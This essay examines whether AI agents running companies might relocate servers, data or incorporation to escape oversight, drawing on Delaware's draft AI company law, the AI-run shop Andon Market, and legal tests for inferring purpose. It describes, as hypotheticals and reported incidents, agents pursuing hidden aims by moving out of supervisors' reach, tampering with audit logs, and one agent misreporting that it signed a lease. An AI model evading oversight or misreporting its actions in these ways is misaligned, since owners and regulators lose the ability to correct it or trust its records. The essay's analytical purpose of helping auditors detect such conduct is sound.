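# Regulatory Arbitrage by AI-Operated Companies as Evidence of Misalignment

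## Companies run by AI agents and the records they leave

Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that lighter rules apply, while hardly changing the activity itself. Companies do this constantly, and mostly legally, for example by incorporating in one state, keeping their accounts in another and renting servers in a third. An AI agent, a software system that makes decisions and acts on them for long stretches without a person approving each step, can do the same for a company it runs. It may move the company to a place with weaker regulators simply to save money. The move may also be a sign that the agent is evading the people and authorities who could correct it, which would be a serious finding.

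Suppose a small company sells bookkeeping software to dentists. The owner funded it, told an AI agent to run it at a profit, and checks on it once a month. The agent cancels the hosting contract in Germany and moves the servers and customer data to a country whose data-protection office has four employees. Hosting costs fall by a fifth. The German regulator used to request the company's activity logs, but the new regulator has never requested records from any company. An auditor later has to explain why the agent made the move. The agent may simply have wanted the lower price. It may have inferred from the owner's complaints about German inspections that the owner wanted to avoid them. Or it may have acquired an aim of its own that was easier to pursue unobserved. The auditor cannot tell from the bank statements which explanation is correct.

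An AI-operated company is one in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day business decisions and humans act as owners or overseers. This includes a shop where an AI manages human clerks, but not a firm whose human directors consult a chatbot. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the AI acts, usually the owner. Oversight is the ability of owners, auditors and public authorities to see what the company does and to correct or stop it. Supervision is the part of oversight that public authorities exercise through reporting duties, inspections and sanctions. The dentists' software company lost supervision when its servers left Germany, but its owner still has oversight if they can read the logs and switch the agent off.

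An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its principals did not give it and would reject if they understood them. Both conditions must hold. An agent told to make a profit has to choose hundreds of smaller aims that nobody dictated, such as finding a cheaper courier, but these are not misaligned if the owner would approve of them or not mind. The test is what the principals want, not what is good for the public. An agent that hides pollution records abroad on its owner's orders is aligned with the owner, even though it harms people living downstream. If it secretly reported its owner's false tax returns to the revenue service, it would be misaligned, though the public might well approve. An auditor who proves that a relocation harmed the public therefore has evidence a court could use, but no evidence about the AI's aims.

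### What exists today

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is run by an AI agent named Luna. Andon Labs, a firm that studies how autonomous AI behaves in real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also mixed up employees' schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a report by the news site SFGate, reports no customers and fast losses.

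Luna has a larger role in the shop's publicity than in law. Andon Market's website advertises an "AI-owned boutique" and carries Luna's signature as "Owner". But the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease themselves, as Backlund recounts in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, and Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs. Luna's principal is therefore Andon Labs. Backlund describes the goal as understanding how AI models behave in situations that he expects to become common, so a shop that loses money may suit him if the losses are instructive. An auditor who assumed that the owners only wanted a profit would misread the company, even though its owners talk openly to the press.

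Other examples provide weaker evidence. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI, a start-up with AI agents as its executives and staff, but this too was a human founder's experiment. A software vendor claims that its agent formed a limited liability company (LLC) in Ohio without any instruction to do so. The only support for this is the vendor's word, so the claim deserves little weight until somebody produces the filing and the prompts that came before it. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent probably could not start an LLC in her state because of the "human touches" in its corporate governance policies, according to Government Technology.

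Nobody appears to have documented a case of an AI-operated company relocating to escape oversight. The nearest thing is a forecast by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), who write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that autonomous commerce "will migrate offshore" unless the United States gives it an accountable home. They name no company that has moved, and they do not say whether the agents or their owners would make the decision. Both also have a stake in Delaware's scheme. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership behind it, and Patibanda-Sanchez's office would administer it. Until a real case is found, any judgment about such a move has to rest on law, economics and experiments with AI agents.

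### Delaware's draft company form

Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and its officials have drafted a bill to create a type of company meant for AI managers, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The work began with a joint resolution that the Delaware Office of the Governor (2025) announced in July 2025. The draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026.

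An AIC has exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. The member may be a person or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The member must put in cash at the start and add capital as needed to keep the company able to pay its debts and above a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. The manager is an AI agent, which runs the business without routine human supervision. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business until a new one is in place, and has 30 days to find it. The member is liable for the company's debts only in limited cases, such as using the company for fraud or letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

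For now an AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state lifts chosen rules for the participants it approves. The programme would run for 30 months, and each test for at most 24. An AIC could test its business only on other organisations, not on individual consumers, and could not go into banking. Applicants would list the rules they want lifted and a committee under the Secretary of State would decide, though the agency that administers a rule could refuse to have it lifted. Lighter rules could come with closer supervision, since a company that joined for the exemptions might have more officials reading its files than before.

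The draft has few rules on location. It requires a registered office and a registered agent in Delaware but has no general rule on where servers or data must be kept, although the committee could add one as a condition of approval. The member, or someone authorized to sign for the member, must sign filings that change the company's name, purpose or ownership, but a hosting contract is ordinary business, which the AI manager handles. If the dentists' software company were an AIC, the AI manager could move its servers abroad without the owner's signature.

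Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who support the form, argue that a legal identity gives injured parties an entity to claim damages from and makes an agent's conduct traceable. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, said in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this". The state also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware puts the state's income from company taxes and fees at more than $2 billion, about a third of all revenue, and quotes Patibanda-Sanchez calling a new entity form "a huge benefit" to the state.

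Most of the criticism concerns the liability shield. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that he saw no overall plan for the fallout. Another law professor, Andrew Baker, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an*. State Representative Frank Burns said in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) that he thinks the shield will encourage the use of riskier models. Fear of losing their jobs, reputations and liberty deters human managers, but an AI manager has none of these to lose, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

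These objections matter to auditors as well as victims. An owner with little to lose from an agent's conduct has less reason to watch it, and can more easily say afterwards that the agent was responsible for a convenient relocation.

The bill has made little progress, and no AIC exists yet. In late October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives, demanded the state's documents on the plan by 9 November. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports his complaint that the shield could protect powerful AI companies and their investors. That same week State Representative Krista Griffith told Delaware Public Media that the state's AI Commission still had questions, so the draft had not gone to the governor or the legislature. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that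 the bill was still waiting to be introduced on 19 November, and on 30 November Fasken reported that it was awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027.

### What the auditor can read

The auditor of the dentists' software company would probably begin with the ledger, which lists the price of hosting before and after the move, the cost of the migration, and the dates. If the hosting bills went up, thrift becomes a less plausible explanation for the move, unless someone finds a saving elsewhere. If they went down, the move saved money, but the ledger does not show whether the agent moved for that reason. It also omits the offers that the agent turned down, so there might be no record of a cheaper host in Poland, for example, unless somebody kept the quotation.

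Hosting contracts state which country's law applies, who may enter the data centre, and when the host must hand over data to an authority. An auditor will notice a clause that keeps inspectors out, but the agent may not have chosen it, since hosting firms mostly write their own standard terms. The correspondence before signature is better evidence because it can show whether the agent asked for the clause.

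Filings with public authorities establish dates, signatures and responsibility, and a company's failure to file a required notice is also informative. Filings are weak evidence of motive, because many give no reasons and the rest give only those the company was willing to tell an official. The Delaware draft limits an AIC's certificate of formation to six items, and the closest to a motive is a statement of the business's purpose. Outsiders would see little beyond that certificate because, as Quinn points out, the draft exempts many records held by regulators from Delaware's freedom-of-information law.

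The owner's instructions are more useful than any of these records for telling whether a scheme was the owner's or the agent's. They include the standing text that describes the agent's job and every later email or chat message to the agent. A message reading "get us away from the German inspectors" would be strong evidence that the scheme was the owner's. The absence of such a message would be much weaker evidence that it was the agent's, because owners can give instructions by telephone, and an agent can act on a preference it inferred from a string of complaints.

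Another record is the agent's log, which lists what it did and when, including the pages it opened, the quotes it requested and the files it copied. The order of these actions can suggest why the agent took them. An agent that looked up inspection powers in nine countries before it looked up any prices may have been trying to avoid inspection, although a careful manager also checks the law before moving customer data. The Delaware draft would require the AI manager to document every action in a signed record, and its sandbox chapter counts everything the agent receives or produces as a record. Neither provision requires the manager to give a reason for its actions. Griffith has said that an attorney would review the logs, but the June draft doesn't include this review.

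Logs can also mislead when the agent writes them. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which a human had to do in front of a notary. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it slipped while using the country menu on a contractor website, so an auditor who finds a foreign contract has to consider that it may be a mistake. Incomplete records can mislead more subtly. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written. Someone who found the policy and the dismissal in the files, but not the reminder, would conclude that Luna had applied its own rule unprompted.

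Agents might also tamper with records deliberately, which would be worse. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee that drafted Delaware's plan, has answered worries about agents breaking out of test environments by saying that those were technical sandboxes, and that a legal sandbox is as different from them as a fire code is from a firewall. That distinction is fair for containment but helps less with evidence. The recent incidents that Fasken cites include agents manipulating records and audit logs, and a regulator who relies on a company's own records could be misled if the company's agents can alter them.

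The last record is stored reasoning, the text that many models write for themselves before they act. It may be the only record in which the agent states its reasons for the move, but researchers dispute how faithfully such text reflects what produced the decision. The auditor may also find none, since the model's operator decides whether to keep it.

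## Regulatory arbitrage, lawful avoidance and evasion of oversight

An auditor who has collected the records of a relocation still has to classify the move, and words like "dodge" and "loophole" are too loose for that. Legal scholars use more precise terms. In his 2010 article "Regulatory Arbitrage," the tax law scholar Victor Fleischer gave a widely used definition of the term as structuring a deal to profit from a gap between what it does economically and how the law treats it. He traced the gap to the limits of legal labels, which can never follow the economics of every transaction exactly.

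Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, gives the example of a bank that owns a share worth $100. The bank must hold extra capital against the share, which adds 1 per cent, so the share really costs it $101. The bank could get the same gains and losses from a derivative, a contract whose value follows the share's. If the capital rule for derivatives is half as strict, the same position costs $100.50. In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy where the price is low and sell where it is high until the two prices meet. Partnoy argues that trading cannot close a gap created by a rule, so the gap lasts until a regulator changes the rule. An AI agent that looks for such savings would therefore keep finding them, and so would its competitors' agents.

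Jurisdiction shopping is a form of regulatory arbitrage in which a company changes which country's law or which regulator it answers to, while leaving its business largely unchanged. Sometimes it can do this without moving any of its operations. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, Delaware law governs an AIC's contracts unless a contract provides otherwise, so an AI manager could choose a different legal system for every supplier.

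Avoidance is broader than arbitrage. It covers any lawful arrangement that keeps a legal burden off a company, including arrangements that really change the business. A brewer that stops making strong beer because of a tax on it avoids the tax but does not practise arbitrage. In tax law, evasion means breaking a rule that applies, usually by hiding or misreporting facts.

Evasion of oversight is defined by the purpose of a move, so it can be entirely lawful, unlike tax evasion, which is illegal by definition. If the human owners ordered or wanted the move, it is owner-directed evasion. If the AI chose the move for its own aims, without its owners' informed consent, it is evasion by the AI.

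### The phrase "perfectly legal"

Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique". Partnoy, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this phrase assumes the legality that needs to be proved. When a company tries a new structure, there is usually no ruling on it yet, so the people behind it are betting, carefully or recklessly, on how a court or regulator will treat it later. Enron, the American energy company, kept debts off its balance sheet by placing them in special purpose entities, separate companies that exist to hold particular assets and debts. Accounting guidance at the time left room for doubt about this practice, which began as arbitrage and led to findings of fraud.

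Partnoy would therefore judge a scheme by what a reasonable person in the company's position would have expected at the time. Urska Velikonja, who commented on a draft of his article, suggested requiring the company to show that its reading of the rules was reasonable. Partnoy also points out that parties can write down their expectations in advance, as some already do in lawyers' opinion letters.

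An owner could easily require an AI agent to write a legal memorandum before every move, since the agent can do so at almost no cost. Suppose the agent that moved the dentists' software company out of Germany had assumed that European data-protection law would stop applying after the move. A memorandum would have exposed the mistake, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers a company established in the EU wherever it processes its data. But the accuracy of a legal forecast does not prove whether the agent's aim is good or bad, since an agent that wanted to get away from its owner could still predict the law correctly.

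Partnoy calls the decision to engage in regulatory arbitrage ultimately a human choice, and he wants scholars to examine whose interests the humans are serving. He cites a study by Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz of trust-preferred securities, which let banks raise money that resembled debt but that their regulators counted as capital. Banks used more of this kind of arbitrage when their managers' interests were closer to those of shareholders, which suggests that arbitrage is a sign of loyalty to shareholders. But Partnoy also thinks that firms that avoid more tax may have more trouble controlling their managers, because complicated structures make managers harder to monitor.

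Both patterns could hold in an AI-operated company, where an AI agent makes the choice instead of a person. The agent might restructure the company out of loyalty to its owner, and the new structure might then make it harder for the owner to check whether the agent was still loyal.

### Whether competition between jurisdictions lowers standards

People suspected companies of moving to escape accountability long before AI. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that this had started a "race for the bottom". He reasoned that states earn fees from incorporations and managers propose where to incorporate, so states compete by pleasing managers, and shareholders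 lose protections. Cary blamed Delaware above all and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

Roberta Romano of Yale became a leading defender of the opposite view. On this view, a company whose managers choose a law that harms shareholders should see its share price fall, pay more for new capital and attract a takeover. In *Law as a Product* (1985), Romano found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies announced that they would reincorporate in another state. Companies often did so when planning something large, such as a first public sale of shares or a run of acquisitions, which fits her view that they wanted predictable law and experienced judges.

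The disagreement is largely about who is harmed by lax law and whether they can do anything about it. Shareholders can sell their shares, but people whose medical or financial data leaks from a badly supervised server have no similar way out. The share price may even rise because the company has shifted the harm onto them. Romano's evidence therefore has little bearing on rules that protect outsiders. It also depends on share prices, which a company with a single owner, such as an AIC, does not have.

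Cary's worry applies better to AI managers, though in a different form. He feared that managers would choose a lenient supervisor for themselves. An AI manager that had acquired its own aims could value a place where it would be harder for people to correct it. Even so, a move to a business-friendly state is not suspicious in itself. Scholars have argued for fifty years about why human-run companies go to Delaware, and they still disagree despite having far more cases to study than anyone has for AI agents.

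### Charges, duties and being watched

Lighter legal treatment can mean that a company pays less, has to do less, or is less visible to others. A charge, such as a tax or a licence fee, only takes money. A duty, such as a safety rule, changes how the company works. Oversight, through inspections or requests for logs, changes what other people know about it. A company that escapes a charge may be as visible as before, so it matters which of these burdens a move removed, though this is not always obvious.

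Suppose a regulator lets companies either submit their activity logs every month or pay €20,000 a year for an exemption, and a company moves to a country with no such rule. If the company had been paying, it has escaped only a charge, because the regulator was not reading its logs anyway. If it had been submitting logs, it has escaped oversight. The rule and the destination are the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell them apart only by finding out what the company did before it moved.

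Duties can be harder to classify because a rule that looks like an ordinary safety rule may also provide oversight of the agent. Suppose a human must approve every payment above €10,000. The approver can stop the agent, so a move that ends this duty reduces oversight even if the agent only wanted to save the approver's salary. The classification describes the move's effect and does not establish its motive.

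A company can also have good reasons to escape observation. Suppose it moves abroad because its home country's security service reads customers' records without a warrant. It pays the same taxes and follows the same safety rules as before, so it has escaped only the surveillance. Its customers would probably approve, and its owner might have ordered the move. Escaping observation is more relevant to misalignment than escaping any other burden, but a move that escapes only observation can still be innocent.

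The move by the dentists' software company may have mixed all of these. Suppose that in Germany it paid a supervision fee of €6,000 a year, had to commission a yearly security test for €14,000, and had to hand over logs on request. The new country requires none of this. The company's accounts will show a yearly saving of €20,000 from the fee and the test. They will show almost no saving from the end of the log requests, which took only effort to answer, although this is the loss that matters most to an auditor.

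What the agent does voluntarily after the move may be more informative than the total saving. If it still pays for the security test although no law requires it, it probably wasn't trying to escape that duty. If it starts sending the owner the logs that the German regulator used to request, there is less public supervision but the owner can see more than before, which is hard to reconcile with an agent hiding from its owner. Neither practice is conclusive, since an agent could keep up appearances on purpose, but both help the auditor examine separately the duties that the move changed together.

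### Why a law-following agent could still practise arbitrage

One remedy would be to build agents that obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law and should refuse illegal instructions. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are also loyal but break the law whenever doing so serves the principal. A henchman still obeys a law when breaking it would be worse for its principal than following it, much as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit.

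A henchman and a law-following agent differ in their attitude to rules. A henchman resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who looks at law only to predict what will happen to him. A law-following agent would behave like someone who accepts legal rules as a guide to conduct, an attitude the philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view.

Neither kind of agent has a reason to refuse a lawful relocation. If the owner asks for profit, the new location is cheaper and no law forbids the move, a loyal agent that follows every applicable law will move the company. This is a short inference from O'Keefe and colleagues' definition. Their safeguard is that the agent refuses illegal acts, and choosing a jurisdiction with lighter rules is usually legal.

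Law-following agents might relocate more often than agents willing to break the law. Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found more regulatory arbitrage among banks constrained by capital rules than among unconstrained banks. A law-following agent is similarly constrained, because it has to comply with an expensive German rule, seek an exemption or leave Germany, while an agent willing to break the law can stay and quietly ignore the rule. The analogy from banks to software is speculative, but if it holds, a lawful relocation could be weak evidence that the agent takes the law seriously.

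A designer could try to close the gap by having the agent follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. But the country that loses the company and the country that attracts it may have opposite purposes, so it is unclear whose law the agent should follow in spirit. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws an agent must follow and how much legal risk it may take. They consider the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law much more important than niche rules, and rules on where a company keeps its servers are fairly niche.

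One option is to have the agent predict how a court would rule, as long as the prediction does not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Such an agent would refuse sham relocations that a court would disregard, but would still carry out real ones. How much regulatory arbitrage this would prevent depends on when courts disregard a relocation.

### How courts infer purpose from structure

Judges have long dealt with people who do not record why they arranged their affairs as they did. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered a woman who had created a company, passed valuable shares through it and dissolved it after six days to pay less tax. The Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but ruled against her because the company had no business and had existed only to transfer the shares. The Court could determine the structure's purpose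 without any finding about her private thoughts.

That case is a source of the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the US tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must pass two tests. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from any effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. The taxpayer normally bears the burden of proof in court. A transaction that passes both tests can also be motivated by a wish to save tax. A taxpayer who relies on expected profit must show that the profit before tax is substantial compared with the tax saved.

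The doctrine has limits when applied to relocation. Congressional staff wrote in their explanation of the 2010 law that it was not meant to disturb certain basic business choices, including whether to use a foreign or a domestic company for an investment abroad. Going abroad therefore proves little by itself. By the same reasoning, moving the dentists' servers would pass easily, because the hosting bill did fall by a fifth.

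Tax treaties are stricter about mixed motives. Under the principal purpose test, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added to its model treaty in 2017, a tax authority can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. A company with a sound commercial reason can still lose the benefit if obtaining it was another principal purpose. The authority needs a reasonable basis in all the facts, but it does not have to prove what anyone thought. The company can keep the benefit if it establishes that granting it accords with the object and purpose of the treaty.

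The OECD's commentary gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to build a plant in a country with lower costs. It finds three suitable countries with similar conditions and picks the only one that has a tax treaty with its home state. The commentary would let it keep the treaty benefits, because its principal purposes were expansion and cheaper production, and the treaty only helped it choose among comparable countries. If an AI agent made a choice like this, a legal test could reasonably excuse it, but the choice would also reveal the most about what the agent prefers. If three host countries cost the same and the agent picks the one with the weakest regulator, cost cannot explain the choice.

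The EU's Court of Justice was more permissive in *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006). The British confectionery group had finance subsidiaries in Dublin that paid tax at 10 per cent, and Britain wanted to tax their profits at home. The Court held that a company may set up in another member state precisely because taxes are lower there. Britain could apply its rule only to "wholly artificial arrangements" intended to escape British tax. A tax motive, however strong, is not enough to prove this. There must also be objective signs that the subsidiary does no real business, which outsiders can check by looking at its premises, staff and equipment. The company must have a chance to show that the subsidiary is genuine, since it is best placed to do so.

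The staff criterion is poorly suited to AI-operated companies. A company run by software on rented servers may have no employees or offices anywhere, so it could look artificial in any country, including its home country. An auditor who borrowed this test would do better to check whether the servers exist and do the work.

The law on debtors who hide assets is older still. In *Twyne's Case* (1601), an English farmer had secretly transferred all his goods to one creditor while another was suing him, but he kept possession of them and went on shearing the sheep. The judges treated such facts as signs of fraud, which lawyers now call "badges of fraud". Many American states list eleven of them in a statute, including secrecy, a pending or threatened lawsuit, a transfer to an insider, continued control by the debtor and a price well below the asset's value.

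Under the uniform statute of 2014, a creditor who relies on the badges of fraud must prove it more likely than not that the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor. One badge is rarely enough, but several together can persuade a court unless the debtor produces clear evidence of a legitimate purpose. Bad intent need not have been the debtor's only motive, so a business reason helps the debtor mainly by making the bad intent less believable.

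This test is the closest of the four to an auditor's task, because the accuser has to build a case from clues that are each weak alone. For a relocation, the clues might be that the company moved three days after an inspector's letter, or that the agent left a new hosting contract out of its monthly report to the owner.

All four tests share a limitation, however. They concern the purpose of a taxpayer or debtor, and when that is a company, they generally treat its managers' reasons as the company's own. A court could correctly find that the dentists' software company moved to escape supervision, whether the owner wanted this or the agent did it against the owner's wishes. The tests can help establish that a move had such a purpose, but an auditor looking for misalignment also has to find out whose purpose it was.

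### Presumed intent in the Delaware draft

Section 81-103 of the Delaware bill presumes that an AI agent intended every act it took or directed someone else to take, and every consequence that an ordinarily prudent individual could reasonably have foreseen. A companion rule presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training.

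That presumes an enormous amount of knowledge for a model trained on much of the public internet. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, under which an agent would count as knowing what people enter during use, and perhaps also what its developers taught it in later training or what appears often in its training data. The presumption about intent is broad too. In American tort law, a person who did not aim at a result generally intends it only if they know it is substantially certain to follow, and foreseeability is normally a test for negligence. The draft could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional when the same conduct by a human manager would be only negligent.

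There is a practical case for this presumption. Suppose the relocated data leaks and a dental practice sues. Its lawyers could show that the agent moved the data and that a prudent person would have foreseen the leak, whereas without the presumption they might have to show what went on inside a model that nobody fully understands. O'Keefe and colleagues take a similarly pragmatic view, arguing that the law should attribute mental states in whichever way best protects society, whatever the truth about the machine's mind.

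The presumption settles whether the agent brought about a result on purpose, which is the part of liability that depends on intent, but it cannot reveal the agent's motive, or why it wanted that result. Weaker supervision was a foreseeable consequence of moving the dentists' data to a country with four data-protection officials, so the draft would presume that the agent intended it. It would presume this of an obedient profit-seeker, an AI that pursues the lawful profit goal its owner gave it and puts no value of its own on being unobserved. It would presume the same of an agent that moved the data in order to hide, and even of one that, judging by its logs, never considered the inspectors. The finding therefore doesn't help an auditor tell these agents apart.

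The section does not mention rebuttal. Courts usually let a party rebut a presumption. If they did so here, a company accused of an intentional wrong would have good reason to produce the agent's logs and the owner's instructions, which an auditor needs. If courts treated the presumption as final, a record of the agent's reasons could not help the company on intent, and the company would have less reason to keep one.

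## What a company can move, and why companies move it

The dentists' software company moved its servers and its data, but a company can also move its incorporation or its operations. It can be incorporated under the law of one state or country, have its operations (its staff, premises and daily business) in another, keep its data in a third, and have its compute, the processors that run its software and its AI agent, in a fourth. Moving any one of these changes only some of the laws and supervisors that the company answers to, so an auditor who hears that a company has "gone offshore" should first ask which part moved.

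### Incorporation

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between an American company's managers and shareholders. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, traces the doctrine to the 1860s, when nearly all companies did business only in the state that had chartered them. Railways later spread companies across many states, but courts kept the rule, largely because having one law for a company's governance is simple.

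The doctrine now covers less than it once did. According to the note, the law protecting employees and creditors developed mostly outside it, so the federal government, the states where a company operates and the state that chartered it each regulate part of the company. If a listed manufacturer in Ohio changed its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, its shareholders would have different rights to sue its directors, but the wage laws it must follow, its pollution permits and its federal securities filings would stay the same. Most AI-operated companies would therefore escape very little public supervision just by reincorporating. An AIC would be an exception, because Delaware would both charter it and supervise its trial in the sandbox. If it became another state's company, it would presumably lose that supervision.

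States sometimes contest the doctrine. According to JD Supra, California applies parts of its own company law to a company from another state if Californians hold more than half of its voting stock and it does most of its business in California. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this for Delaware companies in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), holding that only Delaware law governs their shareholders' voting rights. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the lower court had not decided whether California's statute is constitutional, so the outcome may depend on which state's court hears the dispute. *Dormancy and Delaware* predicts more such conflicts because the US Supreme Court has become more tolerant of state laws that affect business elsewhere.

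A company with one owner can change its state of incorporation with little more than some forms and fees. For a listed company, Akin Gump's *Is It Time to DExit?*, a law firm's guide for boards, lists a shareholder vote, securities filings, consents from other parties and new insurance arrangements. The process leaves board minutes, a document explaining the proposal to shareholders, and a count of the votes. The guide also advises boards to record their business reasons at the time. An auditor can read these documents, but lawyers may have drafted them with a future lawsuit in mind.

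### Recent departures from Delaware

Listed companies have to explain a reincorporation to their shareholders, so their moves and stated reasons are well documented. *DExit Trends*, a tracker kept by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, counted 33 companies worth at least $250 million each that left Delaware between January 2024 and July 2026, mostly for Nevada or Texas, and five that moved in. Press attention to the departures grew after a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in early 2024. The departures are few compared with the 3,579 companies of that size with American headquarters that trade on the two main US exchanges, though not all of those were Delaware companies to begin with. Most companies going public still choose Delaware, and its share of them rose from 77 per cent in 2025 to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026, although SpaceX, by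 far the largest, chose Texas.

The states that companies choose have changed along with the law. *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (2025), from the shareholder voting adviser Glass Lewis, found that 13 of the 18 companies proposing to leave Delaware wanted to go to Nevada and only two to Texas. In May and June 2025, Texas amended its business code to reduce the risk of lawsuits against companies and their directors. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reported that 17 companies asked to move from Delaware to Texas in the 2026 season, and that investors had approved 11 of the proposals by then. Two seasons are not many, but the timing suggests that companies noticed the new law.

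Companies mostly say why they move. *The State of US Reincorporations* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt) examined the proposals that 16 existing companies, not all of them from Delaware, put to a vote in the second half of 2025. Companies could give several reasons. The most common was the legal environment, cited by 81 per cent, followed by Delaware's taxes and fees (50 per cent), the risk of litigation (38 per cent) and business operations (25 per cent). Egan (2026), a lawyer who favours Texas, says in *The Rise of ‘DExit’* that some companies pay Delaware $250,000 in franchise tax solely for being incorporated there, though this is a trivial sum for a company worth billions.

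Companies wrote these explanations to win votes, so they may have chosen the most presentable reasons. *DExit* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, describes three companies without a dominant shareholder that proposed moving to Texas. Shareholders rejected one of the proposals. All three companies stressed their business ties to Texas, and one called its link to Delaware a "historical footnote". Such ties explain why a company chose Texas over Nevada, but not why it chose to move in 2026 if it had already been doing business in Texas for years.

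Who controls a company may explain its move better than its ties do. The law firm Foley & Lardner found that most public companies proposing to move between January 2024 and March 2026 had a founder in charge or a controlling shareholder. Of the twelve companies that Analysis Group lists as leaving Delaware in the first half of 2026, six had a single shareholder with more than a third of the votes. Such people are likely defendants when minority shareholders sue, so they have a personal reason to prefer a state where suing is harder. However, Nolledo and colleagues found significant or controlling shareholders behind only 29 per cent of the moves in late 2025, down from 55 per cent the season before.

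If these moves served controllers at other shareholders' expense, one might expect share prices to fall when companies announce them. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) measured the reaction for 47 companies and found an average change of -0.22 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.86 percentage points. With so few companies and such varied reactions, that average could easily be due to chance. The initiative warns that its sample is small and not representative.

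The Delaware Supreme Court has treated moving a company to a state with lighter liability as an ordinary business decision. TripAdvisor shareholders sued over the company's move to Nevada, which stood to reduce the controlling shareholder's liability. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the court applied the business judgment rule, under which courts normally defer to directors who act in good faith and on proper information. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court added that a stricter standard may apply when a company moves to avoid a pending or threatened lawsuit.

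### Operations

A company that moves its operations comes under different employment law, licensing rules, pollution permits, local taxes and inspectors. Regulators in the markets where it sells can still control its products. The usual reasons for moving are wages, rent, skilled workers and closeness to customers. A factory is expensive to move, while a firm of software agents may need to change little more than its postal address. Records of a move include leases, payrolls, permits and any surviving comparisons of possible sites.

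The largest body of evidence on whether companies move to places with laxer rules is about banks. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, compared 916 deals in which a bank bought a majority of a bank in another country with 7,297 domestic deals. The deals took place between 1995 and 2012 and involved 78 countries. A bank restricted by strict rules at home can expand into a country with laxer rules by buying a bank there. In the cross-border deals, buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than the countries where they bought banks.

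Karolyi and Taboada then asked whether this was harmful. The buyer might be escaping costly rules that had kept it out of profitable business, or it might be taking reckless risks where nobody would stop it. If the deals were reckless, they reasoned, share prices should fall when a bank from a strict country bought one in a lax country. Instead, the bought banks' shares rose by more than market movements would explain, as did the combined value of the two banks, and the gains were larger when the buyer came from a stricter country. They concluded that the evidence fits a benign form of arbitrage better than a destructive one.

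Their test has a weakness that they partly acknowledge. Share prices can rise even when a deal harms the host country's taxpayers, who may have to cover a reckless bank's losses. They also raise the possibility that the buyer's stricter home supervisor will influence the acquired bank, so that a move into a lax country can increase supervision of a business there.

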